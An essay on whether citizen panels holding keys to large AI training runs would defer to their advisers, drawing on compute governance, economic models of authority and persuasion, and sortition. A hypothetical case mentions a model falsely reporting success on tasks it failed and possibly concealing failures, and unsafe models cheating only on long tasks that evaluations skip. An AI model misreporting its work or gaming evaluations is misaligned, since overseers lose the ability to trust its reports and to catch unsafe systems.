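# Would citizen keyholders over AI training runs defer to the staff and experts who brief them?

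## What citizen keyholders would decide, and who would advise them

Citizen keyholders would be members of the public whose consent a company or agency would need to start or continue a very large AI training run. The idea combines two older ones. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that several parties each hold a digital key to the computers that train the most capable models, so that nobody can start a run alone. Democratic reformers have long promoted citizens' assemblies, in which people picked largely by lottery hear evidence and settle a public question. No citizen panel holds a key to a training run today, and no working version of the shared-key system exists. Evidence on how such a panel would behave therefore has to come from similar bodies, such as juries, citizens' assemblies and lay commissions.

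Citizen keyholders would have the power to decide, but they would depend on other people for nearly everything they knew about a training run. They would learn about it from the developer's documents, outside testers, permanent staff and invited experts. They might weigh what they heard, or they might do as their advisers suggested. If they just followed the advice, the advisers would be making the decision, even though the formal right to make it belonged to the citizens.

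### Why the lock would sit on computing power

A model learns from data during training, which takes many thousands of specialised chips for the largest models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for regulating at this point. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that can easily be copied, but chips are physical objects, so a government can find a large cluster of them, deny people access to it and measure how much computing it does. Several steps of the chip supply chain also depend on only a few firms.

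Refusing a training run is far more useful before it starts than after it ends. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The trained model is a file of around one terabyte, which fits on a pocket drive. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

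Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to get anyone's consent before training a model. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps used to measure training). SB 53 starts at 10^26 FLOP and requires transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Developers report their own FLOP totals, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of checking them.

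### Several keys and a threshold

Sastry and colleagues sketched the stronger step, which they call speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. They would divide control of the "start switch" among several parties, and the chips would begin work only once all of them had signed the job cryptographically. Each signature depends on a secret number that only the signer has, and it fits only one file, so a developer who altered the job after approval would have to collect the signatures again. The nearest precedent Sastry and colleagues offer is the permissive action link, which keeps a nuclear weapon locked until more than one authorised person acts.

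Approval need not be unanimous. If a scheme has *n* keys and requires *k* signatures, it takes *n − k + 1* refusals to stop a run. With five keys and five required signatures, every holder has a veto. If only three signatures are required, stopping a run takes three refusals, so a citizen panel with one key could not block a run by itself. Depending on the threshold, holding a key can therefore give citizens a veto or something close to a consultative role.

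In a second design, keyholders would sign rules instead of individual training runs. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, proposed putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controls everything going in and out. This processor would accept new rules only with signatures from *k* of *n* authorised parties, and it would block the chip if no update arrived for a set period, such as three months. One possible rule would require an unexpired licence for any computation above a certain size. Citizens with a key might vote once a year on general limits and never see an individual request. This would be easier for lay people but hardly less consequential, because, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes, whoever sets the rules gains great power over the chips very cheaply.

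Neither design is likely to be usable soon. Ansari graded 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and gave multiparty control of training runs, which has no prototype, the lowest grade. Nobody has settled who chooses the signatories, how they store their keys, or what happens when one of them fails to answer. The last question is a difficult one for a panel of citizens who meet at weekends.

Sastry and colleagues grant that a veto spreads power by preventing any one actor from going ahead alone, but also concentrates it by letting each holder block progress that everyone else wants. A fixed threshold would also become outdated. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take a ninth of that in two years. Unless someone keeps lowering the threshold,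 the runs that matter will fall below it and stop reaching the keyholders.

Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators, independent auditors or an international body hold the keys, and Petrie and colleagues have an international process in mind. The idea of citizen keyholders has to come from the other tradition.

### Panels chosen by lot

A mini-public is a group of citizens, selected largely by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and reach a recommendation or decision. Organisers invite people at random, then choose among those who accept so that the group roughly matches the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members spend their first sessions hearing from experts and interested parties, then deliberate, mostly at small tables with a facilitator who runs the discussion but has no vote. At the end they vote, often under a rule that requires more than a bare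 majority. DemocracyNext, which promotes such assemblies for AI, speaks of finding supermajority common ground. Fortune (2023) lists the best-known cases: the Irish assemblies on marriage equality and abortion, which led to referendums and constitutional change, and the French conventions on climate and the end of life.

Advisers are part of the design from the start. In autumn 2026 about 65 residents of Brussels are meeting to advise the regional government on sustainable digital technology. Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, describes an expert body that oversees the content and the process, informs the discussions and helps analyse the resulting proposals. This is ordinary good practice, but it also means that the same experts are present while the residents learn about the subject, discuss it and have their proposals analysed.

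Most mini-publics advise governments, which can ignore their recommendations and must pass a law to carry them out. A keyholder panel's vote would take effect directly.

### One request, from application to vote

Suppose a developer in an invented country wants to train a model called Larch. The run would take 10^27 FLOP, ten times the threshold at which California's duties on developers begin, and would occupy 100,000 chips for four months. The country's law requires signatures from the national regulator, an independent auditor and a panel of 60 citizens chosen by lot. The panel signs only if at least 40 members vote in favour.

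The developer writes the application. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines what one might contain, based on the approvals that regulators already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The main part would be a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. The developer would also include evidence on the abilities and risks it expects, details of its information security and a plan for testing. The Larch application is 400 pages long. An annex records that a smaller trial version of the model reported success in 11 of 400 trials on tasks it could not complete.

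An evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models, checks the application with whatever access the developer allows. Its staff repeat 100 of the trials and find four false reports of success. They write in their 50-page report that they could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or hidden its failure.

Both documents go to the secretariat, the permanent staff who prepare the keyholders' papers, timetable, options and witness list. The sixty keyholders have jobs and families and will not read 450 pages, and they may not be allowed to. Sastry and colleagues observe that people with a vote or veto need to know the relevant features of a run, but that some of those features are commercially sensitive, so somebody would have to choose very carefully what to share. In the Larch case, the secretariat does this. It produces a 30-page briefing that accurately describes the false reports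 as "occasional misreporting, at rates similar to earlier models", but leaves out the remark about mistakes and concealment to save space. The briefing sets out three options (approve, refuse, or approve with conditions) and recommends the last.

Two technical witnesses, experts who explain or assess the evidence, speak to the panel on its second weekend. One says that a false-report rate of a few per cent is normal and tends to fall with further training. The other says that a model doing 2,000 tasks a day would file dozens of false reports daily, and that what matters is whether it knows they are false. Afterwards, several keyholders want to hear more about this, and a facilitator writes "more on honesty?" on a card. The card joins thirty others, and the secretariat has time to put only ten to the witnesses.

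On the fourth weekend the keyholders vote, 45 to 15, to approve with conditions, and an official applies the panel's signature. The licence lasts three months, less than the length of the run, so the panel will have to meet again to decide whether training may continue. By then the developer will have spent most of the money. The key decision covers approving, refusing, pausing and attaching conditions, and the panel would rely on much the same chain of people for each.

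The evaluator's doubt in this story might have changed some votes, but it never reached the keyholders in writing. Nobody lied to them, but they had no way to know that the doubt was missing.

### Deference and learning

The count of 45 to 15 does not show whether the panel judged the request or went along with its staff, because deference and agreement look the same from the outside. Deference means adopting an adviser's conclusion because of who gave it. The test is whether the keyholder would have followed the opposite advice on the same evidence. A panel member who approves Larch when the secretariat recommends approval is deferring if they would have refused it, on the same papers, had the secretariat recommended refusal. If they would have approved it either way, they have agreed with the secretariat.

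Keyholders can learn a great deal from their advisers without deferring to them. A keyholder may arrive with no idea what a safety case is and leave able to explain why four false reports in a hundred trouble her. Her advisers changed her opinion, but she would still hold it if they changed their recommendation. She does defer to them on the figure itself, since she cannot rerun the trials, and nobody could do the job without some deference about facts. But the evaluator has no special expertise on whether four in a hundred is too many, given what Larch might be good for and who would bear the harm. The case for involving citizens rests mostly on questions like that one, and if they defer on those too, it is hard to see what purpose their key serves.

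The staff's recommendation can decide the outcome even if only a third of the keyholders defer to it. Suppose that 25 of the 60 keyholders would have approved Larch whatever the staff recommended, 15 would have refused regardless, and the remaining 20 would have followed the recommendation. The request would then have passed with 45 votes if the staff had advised approval, and failed with 25 if they had advised refusal.

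Deference also weakens the protection that several keys are meant to give. If the regulator would wrongly approve one dangerous run in five, and the panel, judging independently, would do so equally often, both would wrongly approve only one dangerous run in 25. If the panel follows the regulator's experts instead, the figure returns to one in five and the second signature adds only delay. Real panels would fall somewhere between these two rates, because every keyholder starts from the same developer's application.

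The reversal test is hard to run on a real panel, which hears one set of advice, once. Opposite advice would also normally come with different arguments, which a sensible person might find persuasive on their merits.

### A council to choose constitutions

So far, the public has had a mostly consultative role in decisions about AI. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) count Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as initial steps. According to the political theorist Hélène Landemore, Meta's 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality involved nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, while Anthropic's exercise involved roughly 1,000 Americans in drawing up principles for a model. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a global deliberation that would also not be legally binding. Her later essay, *Let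 The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), comes closer to the idea of citizen keyholders. It argues that a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments could slow the development of dangerously powerful systems.

The proposal with the most detail about advisers is an American one from June 2026, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier 2026). It suggests a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected citizens who would serve for two years. A constitution here is the document that sets out the values and rules a developer wants its model to follow. The council would select three from a pool of submissions, and a company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models to one of them. The council's choice would therefore have real consequences for those companies, although it concerns constitutions and not training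 runs. A working group that includes Frazier and Landemore is now addressing the wider question of who should choose these documents, and has a research agenda on Lawfare.

Council members would go through a three-month briefing before taking up their duties. Experts in government and industry would compile the material, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would probably play a central part in compiling and vetting it. CAISI would also check the submissions for missing components and undue risks, test how models behave under each constitution, and call the council back with sample amendments when it judged that a constitution had become inadequate. Frazier says explicitly that CAISI would not select constitutions, but it would help prepare or review nearly everything the council reads when selecting them.

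Frazier calls the plan a brief sketch and expects others to find flaws in it. It relies on a representative membership to guard against narrow or biased interests, but that does nothing about the briefing. The pool of constitutions would include submissions from the leading AI companies, so industry experts could be teaching the council how to assess their own employers' entries. Council members could at least read the competing constitutions, which are written in ordinary prose, while the Larch keyholders would need help to understand most of their 400 pages of forecasts and test results.

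## How a right to decide can pass to the adviser

Shareholders have the right to replace a company's directors, but they have little control over what the directors do, and the directors often approve whatever the top executives propose. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The law would give citizen keyholders formal authority over a training run. Whether they also had real authority would depend on how much they knew compared with their advisers and how closely the advisers' goals matched their own.

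Two economic models formalize this. In one, keyholders accept a recommendation because they know too little to improve on it. In the other, they weigh the evidence themselves, and correctly, but someone else has chosen which evidence to produce.

### Rubber-stamping

Aghion and Tirole imagine a principal, who has the right to choose a project, and an agent, who looks into the possible projects for her. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and some would turn out very badly, so neither would pick one at random. Both then try to learn more, which takes effort. If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent succeeds, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it. She knows that his tastes differ from hers, but they overlap enough that she expects to do better with his favourite than with a random choice or no project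 at all. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead.

For a training run, the keyholders are the principal, the secretariat is the agent, and the projects are the possible forms of approval, each with its own conditions. The keyholders learn enough to judge the application with probability *E*, and the secretariat's staff do with probability *e*. The keyholders then decide with probability *E*. The staff decide in effect with probability *(1 − E)e*, because their view prevails whenever they know enough and the keyholders do not. Neither group knows enough with probability *(1 − E)(1 − e)*, and in that case the run does not start.

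Suppose a panel of keyholders with four weekends to study a 400-page application has a one-in-ten chance of mastering it (*E* = 0.1), while full-time staff have an eight-in-ten chance (*e* = 0.8). The panel decides 10% of the time, the staff decide 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time, and the other 18% of applications lapse because nobody understood them. The staff therefore settle the terms of 72 in every 82 approvals, although the panel signs them all.

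Those approvals may still be good. Aghion and Tirole use α (alpha) for the share of the best possible benefit that the principal can expect from the agent's favourite option. If α is 0.9, the keyholders lose 0.72 × 0.1, or about 7% of that benefit, by leaving so much to the staff. If α is 0.3, they lose 0.72 × 0.7, or about half.

If the keyholders study harder, they spend more of their own time, and their advisers may also do less work. In the model, agents put in less work when they expect the principal to overrule them.

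| | Keyholders decide | Staff decide in effect | Nobody knows enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.8 | 10% | 72% | 18% |
| *E* = 0.3, *e* = 0.8 | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| *E* = 0.3, *e* = 0.6 | 30% | 42% | 28% |

In the bottom row, the keyholders have tripled their chance of understanding the application, and the staff have responded by putting in less effort. If α is 0.9, the keyholders get 68% of the best possible benefit on average, down from 75% in the top row. If α is 0.3, they get 43%, up from 32%. Keyholders therefore gain most from studying the application themselves when they have reason to distrust the staff.

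Deadlines also give the staff more real authority. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal investigates less when a decision is urgent. They mention outside examiners who get involved only when a thesis reaches them and usually have to accept it. A panel that first sees an application while 100,000 chips stand idle would be in much the same position.

The effect of the panel's size is harder to predict. When several principals share the benefit of a good decision, each has a reason to leave the reading to the others. But one well-informed member may be enough if she can convince the rest. If each of 60 keyholders had an independent 1% chance of spotting a flaw in the application, there would be a 45% chance that at least one of them would spot it. Their chances would not be independent, however, if all 60 read the same 30-page briefing, and nobody would spot a flaw that the briefing left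 out.

Aghion and Tirole note one exception to rubber-stamping. If some projects would leave the principal worse off than no project, and the agent can prove which ones, the principal can withhold approval until the agent does so. Keyholders who refuse by default can likewise make their advisers produce evidence, although the advisers still choose which evidence to produce.

### Persuasion without a lie

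In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study an adviser who must report evidence honestly but chooses which evidence to gather. Their example is a prosecutor before a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that implicates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts everyone implicated, 60% of defendants, even though she knows exactly how the investigation works.

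The same thing can happen with training runs. Suppose the keyholders think a run is safe with probability 0.6, and they sign only if the evidence raises this to at least 0.9. Of 300 such runs, 180 are safe and 120 are not. Without tests, the keyholders refuse them all. If tests show exactly which runs are safe, the keyholders approve those 180, or 60%. A briefer who wants as many approvals as possible will design tests that every safe run and one in six unsafe runs pass. Then 200 runs pass, of which 20 are unsafe. A run that passes is therefore safe with probability 180/200 = 0.9, which just meets the keyholders' threshold, so they sign all 200, or two thirds of the total.

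Such tests need not look suspicious. For example, five in six unsafe models might cheat on tasks that take an hour, while the rest cheat only on tasks that last for days. A briefer who commissions only the one-hour tests would miss these, even while publishing every result and describing the method in full. This could happen without anyone lying or the keyholders making a mistake in their reasoning.

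Let *p* be the keyholders' initial belief that a run is safe and *t* the belief at which they sign, with *p* below *t*. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, their beliefs after the tests must average *p*. They sign only when their belief is at least *t*, and a failed test cannot lower it below zero, so the approval rate cannot exceed *p/t*. Here that limit is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. The briefer reaches it with tests that leave the keyholders exactly at *t* after a pass and certain that the run is unsafe after a failure. If the keyholders signed at 0.75 instead, the briefer could get 80% of applications approved, including half of the unsafe ones.

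Approving 20 unsafe runs in 300 cancels everything the keyholders gained from testing. Someone who signs only when the probability that a run is safe is at least 0.9 must think that approving an unsafe run does nine times as much harm as approving a safe one does good. The 180 good approvals then do 180 units of good, and the 20 bad ones do 20 × 9 = 180 units of harm. The panel would have done equally well by refusing every application, whereas full disclosure would have left it 180 units ahead.

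These keyholders sign because of the test results and would refuse after a failed test no matter who reported it. They are therefore not deferring to anyone, and they would pass the reversal test. Even a fully independent-minded panel can approve unsafe runs that a longer test would have caught.

It is a strong assumption that advisers report every result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where it roughly holds. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals consider a randomised trial only if its organisers registered it before enrolling anyone. They also prove that an adviser who can hide results or make unsupported claims gains no more than an honest one, because a reader who reasons perfectly will discount what such an adviser says. Real keyholders might not discount it, and the Larch panel could hardly allow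 for a gap in its briefing that it did not know about.

### When dependence does no harm

Both models assume that advisers want something different from the keyholders, that learning takes effort, and that the keyholders have nobody else to ask. When the two groups' interests coincide, α equals 1 and the staff can make 72% of decisions at no loss to anyone. Most real advisers' interests don't fully match the keyholders', and much of what they say is opinion that nobody can check, which economists call cheap talk.

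Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from an adviser whose preferences differ from the listener's. In a simple version of their model, the risk of a training run is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, only the staff know where, and the keyholders want safeguards to match it. The staff want safeguards 0.1 lighter. If the keyholders took the staff's figure at face value, the staff would understate the risk by 0.1. The keyholders would expect this and add 0.1 back, so the staff would understate it further. The keyholders therefore can't rely on a precise figure, and the staff can credibly tell them only whether the risk is above or below 0.7. If the gap were 0.02, the staff could distinguish five ranges, but if it were 0.25 or more, the keyholders would learn nothing from them.

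Crawford and Sobel's general result is that communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar, provided they settle on the most informative way of talking available to them. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found the same tendency in the laboratory, where messages became less informative as participants' preferences diverged.

When the adviser picks the tests, keyholders benefit less reliably from having interests closer to the adviser's. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that closer interests can lead an adviser to reveal more or less. The adviser may reveal less because a sympathetic listener needs less convincing. For example, the keyholders who signed at 0.75 were closer to the briefer's wishes than those who signed at 0.9, and they got a worse test.

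A second source of evidence protects keyholders only if it is accurate or the briefer does not expect it. Suppose the panel hires its own tester, who catches half of all unsafe runs and never fails a safe one. If the briefer does not expect this, the tester stops ten of the 20 unsafe runs. A briefer who expects it can loosen the first set of tests so that 40 unsafe runs pass. The tester then stops 20 of those, and the keyholders sign the same 200 applications as before. The tester would have to catch more than five in six unsafe runs to improve on that result against a briefer who plans ahead. An advocate with a reason to argue the other side could also be a second source, and would have a motive to ask which tests nobody ran.

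### Does choosing people by lot make capture worse?

Capture means that people with public power come to serve a group with a stake in their decisions. Political theorists disagree about whether sortition, choosing officeholders by lottery, protects against it. They mostly have legislatures in mind, so their arguments must be adapted somewhat to apply to keyholders.

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argued in a 2014 article, and again in his 2024 book *Lottocracy*, that elections lead to capture. Voters know too little to tell whether their representatives are solving problems, so representatives can serve powerful backers without being voted out. Guerrero would replace elected legislatures with panels chosen by lot. A review of the book in *Boston Review* describes 20 such panels of 450 people, each handling one area of policy. Members serve for three years and begin with a learning phase,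 in which they hear from experts, advocates and people affected by the policy. The organisers might draw the experts at random from a database, and experienced members would oversee the selection.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, spending three years on one subject should raise *E*, and drawing experts at random keeps any single interest from choosing the agent. The random draw does less to stop a briefer from persuading through the choice of tests, because honest experts with no ties to the briefer can present the accurate results just as well as friendly ones. The Boston Review article adds that the experts may be captured before the draw, and that special interests are the most likely to have the time and money to put proposals on the agenda.

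Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, argue that choosing representatives by lottery could make matters worse. People chosen this way arrive with little knowledge of the subject and soon leave. They have to rely on civil servants or lobbyists to explain existing laws and their effects, and officials who dislike a decision can delay carrying it out until the next group arrives. Training would only partly help, because somebody has to decide what it teaches. Longer terms would let members learn more, but would also give outside interests time to win their favor. Members who can never stand for re-election have little to lose by pleasing a future employer. Landa and Pevnick conclude that anyone designing such a body must balance the risk of capture by officials against the risk of capture by special interests.

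Their point about officials fits the rubber-stamping model well. Quick rotation keeps *E* low, while permanent staff keep getting better at the job. In the model, this does damage only to the extent that the staff want something different from the keyholders, so a secretariat with no stake in Larch could hold most of the real authority and do little harm. The worry about future employers instead concerns what the keyholders themselves want. A developer would have little time to cultivate keyholders over four weekends, but with an expensive run at stake it would have strong reason to try.

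Landa and Pevnick also suggest that mini-publics may deliberate well partly because so little depends on what they decide. Once their decisions bind, interested parties have a motive to influence the members. Results from advisory assemblies may therefore make a panel with a veto look safer than it would be. Landa and Pevnick acknowledge that their own argument is theoretical, because there is no country governed by lot to study.

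Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, agrees with the critics about lawmaking. A law touches on so many others that citizen legislators would need years of training, and whoever trained them would have great power over them. For narrow acts of oversight, Bagg thinks the benefits of using citizens outweigh that risk. He mainly proposes a citizen oversight jury that would sit for a few days or weeks and decide whether officials had favoured a private interest in, say, a defence contract. The law would fix the question and the burden of proof in advance, and opposed advocates would supply most of the information. The jurors would need so little preparation that facilitators and educators would have few chances to steer them.

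Bagg sees three advantages in jurors chosen by lot. Powerful groups cannot influence who gets the job, they cannot offer jurors career rewards as easily as they can officials, and the jurors do not share the blind spots of the political class. Cash bribes and threats remain possible, but the police can deal with those more easily than with a hint about a future post. In the rubber-stamping model, a narrow question makes learning easier and so raises *E*. Because the advocates oppose each other, there is also no single agent who controls what the jurors hear.

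A key decision only partly resembles this kind of oversight. It concerns one application and the basic answer is yes or no, but Bagg's jurors would decide whether an official had broken a defined standard, while keyholders would decide whether a run was safe enough to be worth its risks. The keyholders' question looks more like a yes-or-no vote on a bill, which Bagg considers too open-ended for people with little training because they would have to judge the bill's overall wisdom. A statute could narrow the question, for example to whether the developer had shown that the model would not help anyone build a biological weapon, but much of the judgment would then belong to whoever wrote the statute. The power to attach conditions would widen the question again, because somebody has to draft them. Bagg's most serious worry about oversight juries is that one more body with a veto may block useful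 change.

According to Pénigaud de Mourgues in *The Oasis and the Mirage*, Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati's *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024) objects to lotteries mainly because a handful of people would decide "as they see fit" and impose the result on everyone else, who had no say. This objection is separate from the worry about capture by advisers, since it would hold even if *E* were 1 and the staff had no influence. Lafont and Urbinati would rather use mini-publics to inform the wider public, and they see a place for them as a corrective when powerful interests have captured elected politicians. Pénigaud de Mourgues, who observed two French citizens' assemblies, replies that both camps argue about assemblies in the abstract and neglect what happens inside real ones.

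### Compared with ministers and regulators

If citizens did not hold the key, an elected politician or an appointed official probably would, and both depend on advisers too. But a minister also has party colleagues, years in office and voters to answer to. Landa and Pevnick give the most weight to voters, who can judge results without understanding the policies that produced them. Abizadeh (2021), in *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition*, wants a second chamber chosen by lot to protect against capture, but grants that a lottery gives people no way to hold the chamber's members to account.

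But the threat of losing an election is a weak safeguard for training runs. Voters can punish a bad approval only after the harm has happened, and when a run is wrongly refused, they see no harm to punish. Ministers also have many other decisions to make. Aghion and Tirole found that a principal with too many matters to oversee loses effective control and endorses many poor projects without wanting to. Sixty citizens with four weekends to study one application might well understand it better than a minister who gives it an hour.

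A regulator with technical staff would start with a much higher *E* than either. But Bagg cites research on "information capture", in which officials who rely on an industry for information come to favour that industry by default. Regulators may also hope to work for the companies they oversee. A lottery removes most of that temptation, but the people it selects start with less knowledge.

The ceiling on persuasion, *p/t*, does not depend on how the keyholder got the job. A minister, a regulator and a citizen who began at 0.6 and signed at 0.9 would all approve the same 200 applications, but they would differ in how likely they were to ask for a better test. A regulator's engineers might notice that nobody had tried the model on a job lasting several days. A citizen with no career in the industry would have less reason to keep quiet about the missing test, but somebody would probably have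 to point it out to her first.

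## Who sets the agenda and runs the meetings

Keyholders who had and understood every test result they wanted could still approve a run that most of them thought too large, because they can vote only on the proposals that the secretariat writes. Agenda-setting means deciding which questions and options a body considers, in what order and by when. Lang (2008), in *Agenda-setting in deliberative forums*, describes three ways it can shape a decision. Organisers can keep a problem out of the discussion, leave a course of action off the list of options, or choose a decision procedure that favours one result.

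### One offer, take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, modelled a vote in which only one group, which they call the agenda setter, can make a proposal. Voters can only accept that proposal or keep the status quo, even if they would prefer a different proposal.

Suppose a keyholder's ideal training run is size 4, where one unit is 10^26 FLOP, and she dislikes a run that is too large as much as one that is too small by the same amount. If the panel refuses, there is no run, so the size is 0. That is as far from her ideal as a run of size 8, so she will accept any offer up to 8. A secretariat that wants the largest run it can get will propose 8, or slightly less to make sure she signs. She will sign, although she is hardly better off than if she had refused and would have much preferred a run of size 4, which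 the secretariat did not offer.

More generally, if her ideal is *m* and refusal leads to a smaller run of size *r*, the most she will accept is *2m − r*. Her limit therefore depends on what happens after a refusal. The developer might, for example, still have permission for smaller runs.

| Run allowed after a refusal | Largest run she will accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 |

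The worse the alternative to a proposal is for the keyholder, the more the agenda setter can get her to accept. This is a problem for a scheme whose main attraction is that a refusal stops everything, because stopping everything may be a bad alternative for her.

Requiring a supermajority gives some protection. Suppose 60 keyholders have ideal sizes spread evenly from 1 to 7. If a bare majority can approve, the secretariat needs to satisfy someone near the middle, whose ideal is 4, and can again get 8. If approval takes 40 votes, it must also satisfy more cautious members, down to those whose ideal is 3, and can get at most 6.

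School budgets in Oregon offer some evidence that real agenda setters use this power. Districts there needed local voters to approve their spending, and before 1987 a district that lost the vote often fell back on a very low sum or on nothing. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let districts spend at least as much as in the previous year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this made districts much less able to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Keyholders have an advantage over Oregon's voters, since 60 people in a room can tell the staff to come back with a smaller proposal. But they would need to know that a smaller one was possible, and the staff would need time to prepare it.

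### Options, defaults and timing

A second proposal ends the agenda-setter's monopoly if it is a real alternative. In the Larch case, the secretariat let keyholders approve, refuse, or approve with conditions that the secretariat had written. A keyholder who wanted a smaller run, or the same run after longer tests, could not vote for it.

With three options, the order of voting can also decide the result. Suppose 20 keyholders prefer refusal, then conditional approval, then plain approval. Another 20 prefer conditional approval, then plain approval, then refusal. The last 20 think conditions only give false comfort, so they prefer plain approval, then refusal, then conditional approval. Conditional approval then beats plain approval by 40 votes to 20, plain approval beats refusal by 40 to 20, and refusal beats conditional approval by 40 to 20. If the panel votes on two options and then puts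 the winner against the third, the third option always wins. Staff who knew the members' views could produce any of the three results by choosing which option to hold until last, and it would pass with the required 40 votes.

Somebody also has to decide what happens if the panel reaches no decision. If the run cannot start without a signature, the developer will press for a quick vote, because delay hurts it. If the request counts as approved after, say, 60 days without a decision, a secretariat that favours the run can get the developer the full run it asked for just by letting the panel's discussions overrun. A middle course, based on the Oregon safety net, would let the developer go on doing whatever the panel last approved. This protects keyholders as long as they are still content with the earlier approval.

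A developer can get a larger run approved, without persuading the keyholders of anything, by asking after it has rented the chips. A refusal before then leaves everyone roughly where they were, but a later one also means idle machines, broken contracts and perhaps lost jobs. Suppose the keyholder in the example regards these losses as equivalent to missing her ideal by another 2 units. Refusing is then as bad for her as missing it by 6 units instead of 4, so she will accept a run of up to 10.

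The same problem is worse at renewal. When the Larch licence comes up for renewal, most of the money has been spent and one more month of training will bring the whole benefit. A sensible panel would be readier to approve that last month than it was to approve the run, even if its view of the risks had not changed. Members who want to be able to use their power to pause would do better to set the conditions for a pause at the start, when keeping to them seems to sacrifice little.

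### British Columbia, 2004

In all these examples the staff know what they want. Staff at the citizens' assembly that chose a new voting system for British Columbia took care to hide any preference, but critics still accused them of steering the result.

In the province's 1996 election, the Liberals won more votes than the New Democratic Party but fewer seats. In 2001 they won 77 of the 79 seats with 58% of the vote. Their government then asked 160 citizens to decide whether the province needed a different electoral system. The organisers drew names from a hat at local meetings, taking a man and a woman from each electoral district, and added two Aboriginal members. If the assembly recommended a change, the question would go automatically to a binding referendum. This gave the assembly more power than most mini-publics have, but less than a keyholder would have. Much of what follows comes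 from Lang's *But Is It for Real?* (2007). Lang, a sociologist, attended all but one of the weekend meetings and interviewed about a third of the members.

The chair, a former university president, led the planning and the main sessions. Two political scientists wrote and taught the course on electoral systems, and graduate students facilitated the small groups. An all-party committee of the legislature had to approve the senior appointments. The citizen members spent the winter learning, heard the public at 50 hearings in May and June, and deliberated from September to November.

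The assembly began the autumn by choosing criteria. Each small group picked its three most important values and its least important one, and the assembly settled on local representation, proportionality (a party's share of seats should match its share of votes) and choice for voters. Two systems met these criteria, the single transferable vote (STV) and mixed member proportional (MMP). Under STV, each district elects several representatives and voters rank individual candidates, so candidates from the same party compete with each other. Under MMP, voters choose a local representative and a party, and extra members from party lists bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of votes.

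The assembly decided to design both systems in detail before choosing between them. According to the staff's lists, STV needed only about five decisions and MMP needed 15 or 16. The staff advised the members to start with STV, because an early success would be good for morale. They finished it by Sunday lunchtime and went home pleased. At their next meeting they got stuck on MMP, where each decision affected the others, and a group of members met informally on Saturday night to rescue it. They ended with an outline that left several important questions open, which the staff suggested settling later if the assembly chose MMP. At the meeting after that, the members debated the two systems for three hours and voted 123 to 31 for STV. Lang heard a gasp in the room when the result appeared, since nobody had expected such a wide margin.

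The order of work may well have contributed to it. The members were comparing a finished system, which they associated with a good weekend, with an unfinished one that had given them a bad weekend. They had also learned from experience that MMP was complicated. Much of that complexity would have been there in any order, though, and a voter might reasonably count it as a fault.

A ruling about the size of the legislature probably mattered more than the order of work, because it changed what MMP could offer and not only how the members felt about it. The assembly's written mandate did not say whether it could recommend more than 79 seats. After some discussion the staff advised that it could not, and they did not reopen the question when a few members kept pointing out that the mandate set no such limit. With the total fixed, adding party-list seats meant having fewer and larger local districts,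 and two districts already covered more than 160,000 square kilometres each. Several members told Lang afterwards that the ruling had probably biased the process towards STV.

But there are good explanations that do not involve the staff. Many members distrusted political parties. They thought representatives obeyed party leaders and neglected their districts, and party lists would have given those leaders more power. STV let voters choose among a party's candidates. The assembly had also kept politicians away from its meetings to protect its independence, so members rarely heard a party's side of the argument. One member said it was a shock when a candidate asked, after the decision, how STV would work from a party's point of view.

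The members also rejected some of what their lecturers taught them. A staff lecture had presented stable majority government as the existing system's greatest virtue. In discussion, members objected that a stable government could impose its will on voters for years. Every small group later named strong majority government as its least important value, so the members had not simply adopted their lecturers' categories.

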